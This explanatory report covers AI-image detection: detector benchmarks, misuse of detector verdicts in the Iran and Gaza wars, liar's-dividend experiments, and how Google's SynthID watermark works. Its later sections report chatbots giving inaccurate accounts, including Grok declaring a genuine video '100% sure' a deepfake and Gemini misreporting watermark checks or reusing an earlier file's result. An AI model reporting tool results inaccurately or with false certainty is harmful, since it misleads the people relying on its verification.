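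REALIS also tested 18 configurations of freely available vision-language models, which are general AI models that can read images and answer questions about them. None was trained for the task. The best on clean Expert images was the largest, Qwen3-VL 235B, with an AUC of 0.734, about the same as the best conventional detectors without retraining. On processed images the best was Gemma-4 31B with 0.622, ahead of every conventional detector that had not been retrained. The median across all 18 was 0.625 on clean images and 0.538 on processed ones. Letting a model reason before it answered worsened its results in both cases tested. The AUC of Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, fell from 0.706 to 0.613.

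These scores are far below those of the two leading models that beat young adults in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues. REALIS tested other models on varied subjects and much harder images, so the results don't conflict. One vision-language model's success doesn't mean another will do well.

Processing also changed the kind of error detectors made. Among 14 detectors examined more closely, the conventional ones missed many more fakes after JPEG compression. The one vision-language model among them missed fewer fakes but flagged more real photographs, however the images were processed. The same compressed image can therefore pass one kind of detector because compression has removed the traces of AI generation, and be flagged by another because it looks degraded.

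### Detectors and people on the same images

Liu and colleagues had 50 people judge images from a collection of more than 30,000 made by 27 generators. Ordinary participants were right 76.9% of the time, computer vision experts 88.3% and the detector MIRROR 89.6%. Specialists in detecting AI-generated images did better than MIRROR. Some other detectors also beat ordinary participants, including DDA (88.1%) and Ojha's detector (80.0%), but NPR scored 65.3% and AIDE 19.7%.

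Liu and colleagues describe MIRROR's score as balanced accuracy, but it seems to count only AI-generated images. One rival detector scored 0.1% on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image, which would be almost impossible if half the score came from real photographs. The comparison therefore shows that MIRROR catches more fakes than most people do, but not whether it raises fewer false alarms.

MIRROR did as well on the images that people found hardest as on the rest. In Liu and colleagues' test, it caught 89.5% of the fakes that participants had rated as realistic or had taken unusually long to judge. Its detection rate varied by generator, at 63.5% for images from Imagen 4, 70.7% for Google's Nano Banana and 92.1% for GPT-Image. If people and detectors tend to misjudge different images, each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

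In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to mark one or two suspicious points in each of 52 AI-generated images. They compared these marks with the results of 16 methods that colour in the parts of an image that most influenced a detector's verdict. When a picture contained a person, people mostly marked the person, especially the face and hands. The coloured areas matched people's marks best in pictures without people. The match was much weaker for specific complaints, such as impossible physics or nonsense lettering. Poletti and colleagues conclude that detectors rely on combinations of small visual features that don't correspond to any fault a person would name. A coloured area over a hand therefore doesn't mean that the detector has found a badly drawn hand, and an editor who publishes it as an explanation may be giving a reason that played no part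 in the verdict.

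## Commercial detectors and photographs of the Iran war

Few people who doubt a picture will download an open detector and choose a threshold for it, because it is easier to upload the picture to a commercial website that returns a verdict and usually a percentage. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, people used such verdicts in arguments about which pictures were real. In April and May 2026, Blachez and colleagues tested five commercial detectors for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, using pictures from the war.

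### Five products and 45 pictures

The team took 15 authentic images from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times and Google Earth, and made two altered copies of each. The light edits were the improved lighting and blurred backgrounds described earlier. For the heavy edits, they asked an AI tool to change the image's meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site or repainting a plane to look Iranian. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edited five of the pictures, and the team cropped off the mark that Gemini adds. They then submitted all 45 images to the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted any score of 50% or more as an "AI-generated" verdict.

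The table shows how many pictures, out of 15, each product classified as AI-generated. The last column gives d′, a measure of how well each product distinguished heavy edits from genuine photographs, calculated from the counts with the usual correction for small numbers.

| Product | Genuine photographs | Light edits | Heavy edits | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 | 1.0 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 | 2.1 |
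| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 | 2.1 or 2.4 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |

Ten of the 75 verdicts on genuine photographs (13.33%) were wrong. NewsGuard's report gives two conflicting figures for Hive on heavy edits, nine of 15 (60%) and a detection rate of 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15.

The two products that cleared every genuine photograph, Hive and Sightengine, also missed the most heavy edits. A detector whose scores tend to run low will do both at a fixed cut-off of 50%. If Hive caught nine heavy edits, it separated altered pictures from genuine ones as well as ZeroGPT did, but it leaned towards answering "real" (a c of about 0.8) while ZeroGPT leaned towards "AI" (about −0.3). With a lower cut-off, Hive could probably have caught about 14 heavy edits, as ZeroGPT did, with about three false alarms.

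The detectors differ in more than their cut-offs. AI or Not raised fewer false alarms than ScamAI and caught more heavy edits. ScamAI could not have matched it on both by moving its cut-off, since that would improve one figure and worsen the other. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said the company has more advanced models than the one tested and that these can catch lighter edits.

The companies mostly blamed the pictures for the false alarms. Dennis Ng of ScamAI said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that ScamAI could tune its models for particular uses. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who runs AI or Not, also pointed to low image quality. Rawad Baroud, who runs ZeroGPT, listed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news pictures from war zones often combine several of these. These explanations are plausible, since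 open detectors also make mistakes on photographs unlike those in their training data. But Hive and Sightengine classed the same 15 photographs as real, so a detector can judge such pictures correctly. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions.

The five products disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures. Running a picture through several detectors therefore seldom settles whether it is real, and it makes it easier for people to find the answer they want. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 genuine photographs as AI-generated, and the five products together raised ten false alarms, so between six and ten of the photographs were flagged by at least one product. Someone who wanted to discredit one of these photographs, picked at random, had a 40% to 67% chance of finding a product that labeled it AI-generated.

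### What 15 photographs can establish

A product with no errors on 15 photographs may still make errors often. If Hive wrongly flagged 18% of genuine war photographs, it would still clear 15 in a row about one time in 20, so the test can rule out only rates above roughly that level. This uncertainty matters a great deal in a feed where 5% of pictures are heavy edits. If Hive caught 60% of those edits, about 76% of its flags would be right at a 1% false-positive rate and about 15% at an 18% rate, and the test result is consistent with both rates.

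The ranking of the products is also uncertain. ScamAI wrongly flagged six photographs and Hive flagged none. If the two were equally prone to false alarms, all six errors would come from the same product only about 3% of the time, so the difference between them is probably real. ZeroGPT made three errors, and the same calculation comparing it with Hive gives 25%, which is no evidence of a difference.

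Fifteen photographs are enough to cast doubt on the 95.3% detection accuracy that ScamAI advertises on its website. If that figure meant that the tool wrongly flagged 4.7% of genuine photographs, the chance of six or more false alarms in 15 would be less than one in 20,000. The company says that accuracy varies with the type of media, and NewsGuard used the cheapest version. The advertised figure evidently does not apply to that version's results on war photographs.

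### The café video

In March 2026 rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Some viewers thought they saw six fingers on Netanyahu's hand in a video and took him for an AI-generated stand-in. The fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact showed that the apparent sixth finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger. Grok, the chatbot built into X, nevertheless cited the six fingers as a sign of AI, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

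Netanyahu then posted a video of himself visiting a café. NDTV reported that viewers objected that the coffee defied gravity and his face changed shape, and that one of Grok's replies began "Yes, 100% sure—it's an advanced AI deepfake". A deepfake is a video, picture or recording fabricated or altered with AI to look authentic. Other users uploaded the clip to Hive, which scored it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues found anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts sharing the result as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

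The video was genuine. Reuters matched its background to stock footage of the café, and the café posted its own photographs and videos of the visit, according to iAfrica. PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves to a video that a design studio posted in September 2025. GetReal Security, a detection company that image-forensics researcher Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. Two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results from their own analysis but established that the date on the shop's terminal was in 2026.

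The café's own pictures are probably the strongest part of this evidence. A forger could copy a real café's beams and shelves from old footage, but would find it harder to get the café to publish matching pictures.

NewsGuard attributes Hive's mistake to a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background. Its test results fit this explanation. Hive flagged four of the 15 lightly edited photographs and nine or 11 of the heavily edited ones. A flag from Hive therefore raises the odds that a picture was heavily rather than lightly edited by a factor of only about two to three. This is a rough guide to video, because the test used only a few still photographs, but it shows that a score of 96.9% can be of little help in judging whether an event happened. Sofia Rubinson, who worked on the test, told iAfrica that NewsGuard uses Hive only for a first assessment.

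People also used what looked like forensic analysis against photographs from the Iranian side. On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran, and the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed it for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency. According to Tech Policy Press, "heatmaps", coloured overlays that seem to mark suspicious areas, circulated as evidence that these authentic images were fake. Such an overlay may come from a flawed method, or somebody may have made it up, and most viewers have no way to tell.

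### The photograph of a burned child

A free detector had been used the same way in an earlier war. In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government's official Twitter account posted a photograph that it said showed the burned body of a baby killed by Hamas. The commentator Ben Shapiro reposted it on 12 October. That afternoon Jackson Hinkle, an anti-Israeli influencer with more than half a million followers, replied with a screenshot from AI or Not, which had labelled the picture AI-generated. Critics then accused Israel of spreading AI propaganda, according to PetaPixel's *App That Claims to Identify AI Images Embroiled in Israel Hamas Argument* (2023). Some people already had reason to be suspicious, because Israel and President Biden had said Hamas beheaded 40 babies, a claim the White House later withdrew.

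404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* gives the fullest account of the checks. The reporter ran the picture through AI or Not again and got the same answer, but four other detectors and Farid's own classifiers classified it as real. Farid then examined the picture itself and found that a table leg and its screw had clean, straight edges, which generators of the time rarely produced. The shadows of a man's fingers, a sheet and what looked like a gurney were all consistent with a single light above them. Farid concluded that no part of the picture was AI-generated, but could not say what it showed or when it was taken, and said that identifying a body was a question for a coroner.

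Part of this reasoning is weaker now because newer generators often get shadows right, but another of the reporter's checks would still be useful. Israel's post included two other photographs, one showing the same body from a different angle, and AI or Not classified both as real. If a detector gives opposite results for two views of one scene, at least one result is wrong, unless somebody faked only one of the images.

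The errors did not favour one side. A detector on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face scored a genuine New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed by Israeli bombing as 52% likely to be artificial. That is close to a coin toss, but 404 Media pointed out that anyone can quote it in support of either answer. According to Poynter (2023), a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, also wrongly described a graphic image from the war as AI-generated and later disappeared. Poynter found that most of the false material fact-checkers dealt with was real footage from other places or years.

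### The liar's dividend

The accounts that shared these verdicts gave their followers a reason to ignore inconvenient evidence. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gets from dismissing true evidence as fake, which is plausible because everybody knows that fakes exist. The person is usually someone the evidence embarrasses or accuses. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", years before the public could generate pictures with AI.

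Lawyers have tried the same argument in court. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, a January 6 Capitol riot defendant, who called the prosecution's evidence deepfaked. Tesla's lawyers argued that recordings of Elon Musk's remarks on self-driving cars might be deepfakes. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, argues that such a claim can help the defence even if it never persuades the judges. Audiences also reject true material as deepfakes of their own accord, as *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes in Sudan.

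*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported the first experimental test. In five online surveys between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an embarrassing remark. In most of the surveys, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement that called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated their support for the politician.

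After a written story, both statements increased support for the politician. Across four surveys, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations with the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 with the attack on opponents. In the first survey, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable to the politician. The fifth survey asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, and 44% of people who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial of this kind. Earlier surveys had asked a vaguer question and found no reliable fall in belief.

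The statements mostly failed after a video. In February 2021 neither helped. In November 2022 the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty again had no effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest the results may have changed because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, because the second survey followed an election, or because it drew on a different pool of participants. The text and video conditions are also not quite comparable, because the politician had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake in the video condition but only had to deny a story in the text condition.

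One of the five surveys tested whether politicians gain more support by calling a story misinformation than by simply denying it. Calling it misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising and 0.06 more than a plain denial, though the second difference was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to deny stories, so part of the benefit may long predate AI.

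In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a much larger effect with video. In early 2024, they showed 182 German participants, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and said the politician had allegedly been drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, or roughly one standard deviation. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated, by about 0.9 points out of seven.

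The two results conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared lying with apologising, and the apology confirmed that the politician had done something wrong. Their experiment had no group that read no response, so some of the 1.2-point difference may come from the apology hurting the politician rather than the lie helping. Only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from participants believing the clip was fake. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with silence and did not test an apology. Grohmann's German participants also knew little about the politicians, whereas about half of Schiff's videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made the videos harder to deny.

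Neither experiment used a still photograph. People may well find a photograph easier to dismiss than a video, but these results cannot confirm that.

Political loyalty probably makes it easier to dismiss real images as fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans real and fabricated political videos, and partisans were more likely to call a real video fake when it damaged their own side. The difference between the parties was larger for real videos than for deepfakes, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

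### Does news about fakes make people doubt real pictures?

Warnings about AI could make true evidence easier to dismiss, because people who already expect fakes are more likely to believe a liar who calls the evidence fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020 that placed a short warning above a video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it.

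The warning made people more likely to call the deepfake fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, but also the real recording, by 0.73 points. It made people more suspicious of both recordings without improving their ability to tell real from fake.

The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. Of the viewers who had not read the warning, 24.2% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who had. Viewers who had read the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to answer correctly that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

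Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found a similar pattern with news items that combined a headline and an image. They showed 897 Canadian adults explainer videos on how ChatGPT and Midjourney can produce either political disinformation or art. The videos made people more willing to call news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

These warnings came without instruction. Lessons that teach people which flaws to look for seem to do less harm, though the evidence is not conclusive. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, the illustrated lesson initially lowered accuracy on real photographs by 4 points, but after two weeks the drop was about 1.5 points. Participants' willingness to share real images did not fall significantly.

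The largest test found little loss of trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Early in 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. One asked which picture in each of three pairs was AI-generated, and the other asked where the pictures were taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

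Readers who took the AI quiz were about 0.3 standard deviations more worried about disinformation, but their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by only 0.05. An earlier version of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reported a fall of 0.1. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern.

The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Ternovski and colleagues asked about the clip directly below the warning and found a large effect. The German team asked about trust in whole outlets, which seems to change much less. Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's false claim of fakery did not lower general trust in the media compared with silence, although in one survey people who read the claim trusted the media slightly less than people who read an apology. Grohmann and colleagues also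 compared the claim with an apology and found no significant difference in trust. People can therefore keep trusting a newspaper while refusing to believe a particular picture in it.

Doubt may send people back to sources they trust. In the three days after the AI quiz, readers who took it visited Süddeutsche Zeitung's pages 2.5% more often than the comparison group, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. But 94% of the participants already paid for the newspaper. People who get their war photographs from strangers' posts may have no trusted source to return to, and they are the most likely to see a screenshot from a detector.

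## The White House arrest picture and Google's SynthID watermark

The commercial detectors in the arguments over war pictures estimate from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. A watermark should allow a firmer answer, because the tool that reads it looks only for a signal that the generator deliberately put into the pixels. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes how reporters at the American news site used Google's watermark, SynthID, to check a picture that the White House had posted. They checked it three times on 22 January 2026 and got three conflicting answers.

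### Hiding a signal and reading it back

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the image version of SynthID. One neural network, the encoder, makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture. Another, the decoder, scores how likely any picture is to contain those changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, and one decoder can serve them all. Some other watermarks are added during generation, which ties each one to a particular generator.

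The two networks learn together. In training, the encoder marks a picture, and the software then applies a random edit, such as cropping, compression, rotation or a colour filter, to both marked and unmarked pictures. The decoder has to recognise which ones carry the mark. Each round of training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, so the encoder learns to hide signals that survive editing and the decoder learns to find what is left of them. Let x be a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random edit. Training looks for the f and g that make the average of this sum as small as possible:

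ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1).

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means "marked" and −1 means "not marked". The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture to a small amount ε. Without that limit, the encoder could stamp a logo across the picture.

A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and black-and-white pictures and flat logos have few places to hide it. Gowal and colleagues note that a developer can choose not to watermark nearly uniform images. To check that the watermark was invisible, they had people look for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without it.

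A watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits (zeros and ones) that can identify the company whose generator made the picture. The version of SynthID that Google offers to other companies stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

### How a reader rules out coincidence

A shorter message is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a mark has 32 bits, and the reader accepts a picture when at least 28 of them match the expected string. The reader will also extract 32 bits from an unmarked picture, but they will be arbitrary. If each bit is like the toss of a fair coin, all 2^32 possible strings, or 4,294,967,296, are equally likely. The number of strings with no more than four wrong bits is

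1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449,

where the terms count the strings with zero, one, two, three and four wrong bits. An unmarked picture would therefore pass by accident about once in 104,000 times.

Allowing four wrong bits lets the detector recognise damaged watermarks. If each bit has a 95% chance of being correct after editing, the detector will accept about 98% of marked images. At 90% per bit it will accept 79%, and at 80% only 20%. Lowering the requirement to 24 matching bits would raise that last figure to 83%, but about one in 286 unmarked images would then pass. Among the 950,000 human-made images in the earlier feed example, the strict rule would cause about nine false alarms and the looser rule more than 3,300.

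SynthID does not depend on this coin-toss calculation, because the bits that a real decoder extracts from unmarked pictures are not fair coin tosses. Its decoder gives a separate score for whether any mark is present, and Gowal and colleagues describe setting the threshold by experiment. They compare a new picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

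If nine of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If the watermark reader reports a mark only when p is 0.1% or less, it will raise a false alarm on at most one unmarked picture in 1,000, as long as new pictures resemble those in the comparison set. The reader also compares the score with those of pictures known to be marked, so it can give no verdict when the score fits neither group well.

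Google tested the version for other companies on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, with the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest ones. The rate was lowest, at 98.06%, when several strong edits were combined. The best competing system, a free one from Meta, found 83.37% after the strongest edits. Google chose the edits and ran the tests on its own product, so these figures may somewhat overstate its performance. The tests also did not measure the false-alarm rate of the checker that the public uses, and they did not cover every kind of edit. For example, the EBU saw SynthID miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

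### What a missing mark leaves open

Suppose a fact-checker runs 1,000 suspect pictures through a watermark detector. Half the pictures are AI-generated, and half of those carry a watermark the tool can detect. If the detector almost never misses a watermark and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will find about 250 watermarks and wrongly report one on a human-made picture an average of once for every two such batches. More than 99% of the watermarks it reports will be real. But 250 of the remaining 750 pictures are also AI-generated, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 33%.

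If 90% of the AI-generated images had readable marks, the chance that an unmarked image was AI-generated would fall to about 9%. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that an image is real mostly because some generators don't add marks, and better software for reading the marks would barely help.

Finding a SynthID mark is strong evidence that someone generated or edited the picture with a tool that adds it. The mark does not show what the tool changed, so a photograph that someone only brightened can carry the same mark as an invented scene. An attacker might also forge a mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking the picture against a stored record of images produced by Google's generators. People can also remove marks, and some online tools claim to do this.

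### Three answers about one picture

The White House account on X posted a picture that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, told The Intercept that she had not been crying. The White House did not dispute that the picture was altered, and a spokesperson replied that "the memes will continue". Noem's photograph was enough to expose the alteration, but The Intercept's reporters also wanted to know whether it was made with Google's AI.

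At the time, Google told the public to use its chatbot, Gemini, to check images for SynthID. The reporters uploaded the White House picture, a copy they had cropped and re-saved, and Noem's photograph. According to Gemini's first answer, SynthID results showed that the first two were "likely generated or modified with Google AI", while Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this answer.

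A few hours later, a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result and asked for the files. When the reporters tried again, Gemini's second answer did not mention SynthID, although they had asked for it by name, and classed the White House picture as "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which was true only of Noem's version. In the third answer, less than an hour later, the SynthID result was that Google's AI had not made the picture, with a warning that the tool could not check for other companies' products.

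Google never explained the discrepancy. It repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first question, which the reporters had not kept.

### The mark, the reader and the chatbot

The picture's watermark may have been missing or damaged, the detector may have made a mistake, or the chatbot may have misreported the detector's result. A weak watermark cannot by itself explain why the answers changed, because it is equally weak each time someone uploads the same file. The detector should also give the same file the same score each time, unless Google changed the detector between the tests. Google can update it at any time, but its staff could probably have easily identified a change made within those few hours.

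The chatbot is the most likely source of the changes. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. The reply therefore mixes a measurement with a language model's interpretation, and users can't reliably separate the two. Gemini may not have checked for the watermark at all before giving the second answer.

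It is harder to say whether the first or the third answer was right. If the watermark reader's false-alarm rate is near 0.1%, it is unlikely to have found a mark in an unmarked picture. Either the picture had a mark that the third answer failed to report, or the first answer reported a mark that the reader had not found. The chatbot could have given the first answer without any watermark, because it had Noem's photograph to compare and the two faces were plainly different. Google could not reproduce the result with the same files, which also suggests that the reader had found no mark, although Google's staff may have used the same unreliable method. Most people could not easily check for the mark without Gemini, because Google had opened its separate detector only to selected journalists and other testers.

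Six months later, a controlled test showed that Gemini could misreport whether a file had a SynthID watermark. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk used an AI-generated picture of a confused robot, a phone photograph of a confused fact-checker, and a short video of each. In each of four separate Gemini chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked whether it had the watermark, then did the same with a second file. The first answer was always right, but the second always repeated it, so Gemini reported a watermark in real files uploaded after AI-generated ones and no watermark in AI-generated files uploaded after real ones. Schenk's colleagues got the same results with other files.

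Gemini's correct first answers show that the watermarks were present and that the detector could find them. After each question, Gemini displayed a notice that it was contacting a detection tool, so the tool may well have worked both times while the chatbot attached the earlier result to the later file. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's own tests supported this. Anyone who had checked several files in one chat before then had reason to check them again.

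That fault does not explain the January case, because Gemini kept repeating the same answer in the faulty chats, while The Intercept got different answers. But a similar mix-up between files could explain the second answer. If Gemini had confused the White House picture with Noem's, both the "stoic" description and the word "authentic" would have been correct for Noem's picture.

A photographer's complaint from February 2026 could have the same cause. According to Tellerrandstories (2026), Gemini reported a SynthID mark in a photograph taken with a Canon camera and edited in Adobe Lightroom without generative AI. The photographer cites Adobe's signed record of the edits, but this is only the photographer's account, and nobody has published an independent check of the file.

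On 7 October 2026 Google opened a separate SynthID Detector website to everyone, so people could use the detector without going through the chatbot. Kohli (2026) announced it for the company in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images said the labels were wrong. Google updated the detector after Full Fact's investigation.

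If the chatbot played no part, either the pictures carried marks or the detector was wrong. An aide may have used an AI editing tool before passing on a photograph, which would have marked it without the posters' knowledge. Five false alarms seem unlikely given the detector's advertised accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a checker would need to examine about 5,000 unmarked pictures, on average, to get five false alarms. At the rate in the 32-bit example, it would take more than half a million. Google bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so journalists are unlikely to have checked anywhere near that many.

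Google's update suggests that it found something to correct in either the watermark reader or the wording of its results. A fault in the reader is plausible because the 0.1% limit holds only for pictures like those in the comparison set. Photographs that a phone has processed heavily and a social network has compressed may score higher than the unmarked pictures Google used to set its threshold. If that was the problem, Google could have corrected it by adding such photographs to the comparison set, without changing existing watermarks.

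A false positive from a watermark detector may do more damage than one from an ordinary detector, because people have good reason to trust watermarks. If Google's own site wrongly reports a SynthID watermark in a politician's real photograph, the politician has to persuade the public that Google made a mistake about its own watermark.

### A fake hospital picture and a cropping test

The watermark can also quickly show that a picture is AI-generated. In July 2026 a picture spread online of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes and apparently in great distress. It was believable because McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark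 was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and reposted them.

The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* calls this a first, but there was at least one earlier case. Six months before, The Intercept's account of the Levy Armstrong picture mentioned that SynthID had helped to expose a fake photograph of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in the custody of federal agents.

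In both cases, the picture had a watermark for checkers to find. If somebody had made the McConnell picture with a generator that adds no watermark, the same check would have found nothing, and people who wanted to believe the picture could have cited that result as evidence that it was real.

A checker can also find no watermark in a marked image that has been heavily edited. In July 2026 Reuters tested the public checker for Meta's watermark, Content Seal, and it failed to identify some images made with Meta's AI after they were cropped. According to the EBU, Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits but might not survive a heavy crop.

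That weakness matters because people often crop pictures before sharing them. If every generator added a mark but cropping hid it in half of the AI-generated pictures a journalist checked, finding no mark would again lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 33%.

In Google's own tests, SynthID's decoder found 99.97% of watermarks after the strongest crops, rotations and other changes of shape. This does not prove that SynthID survives cropping better than Content Seal, because Google tested only edits that preserved a picture's quality and meaning, and the crops in the Reuters test may have been much more severe. A fair comparison would require an independent tester to crop images from both companies in the same way.

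### Who marks images, and who does not

Google announced SynthID in August 2023 for a small group of customers. By May 2025 it had marked more than 10 billion items, and a year later more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land. These totals don't show what share of all AI-generated images has the watermark.

The larger change in 2026 came in May, when Google's competitor OpenAI began using SynthID for its images and released a checking tool, as Indicator reported. In September, the charity Full Fact used the watermark to trace a false picture of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI's tools (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026). Images made with OpenAI's products before the change do not have the mark, so an old fake can still pass the check.

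Although Google and OpenAI used the same watermark, in July Gemini could recognise only marks from Google's tools, and people had to use OpenAI's website to check for OpenAI's. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the SynthID Detector website reads marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple's to follow. Massin (2026) also names the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among Google's partners in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

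Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, use their own watermarks and checkers. ByteDance's checker covers images and videos from TikTok, CapCut and several of its other apps. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin therefore has to try at least three websites, and can still find nothing if the picture came from somewhere else. Midjourney, xAI (which makes Grok) and Black Forest Labs (which makes the FLUX models) are not on Google's list of partners or among the four companies that its website covers. Some of them may use other signals, but a SynthID reader will not detect those signals.

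Images from models that anyone can download are harder to watermark reliably. SynthID adds its mark after the picture is complete, and someone running a generator on their own computer can skip a step like that. The EU's marking rules apply to companies that provide generative systems, which helps with popular commercial products but probably does little to stop a determined hoaxer. Gowal and colleagues accept that watermarking alone will not solve misinformation, and that it would need to be one of a set of tools that the major companies and governments all adopt.

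### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a watermark reader. From February 2026, Full Fact tested three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims it was about to check. For each claim, its reporters asked a neutral question that a reader might ask, then asked it again after publishing the article. They recorded 39 major errors in five months.

Full Fact's list has 33 entries from before its articles appeared and six from afterwards, and one entry can cover several chatbots. In 14 of the 33, at least one chatbot accepted a fake or AI-generated picture or video as real. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged cabin window on a Ryanair flight. Grok also accepted an AI-generated image of burning ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in London, where a real arson attack had taken place. A chatbot made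 the opposite mistake in only one entry, when Gemini 3.1 Pro classified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It did so again after Full Fact's article was online.

The list cannot give an error rate, because it does not include how many questions the chatbots answered correctly. It also cannot show that chatbots lean towards answering "real", because Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a genuine picture.

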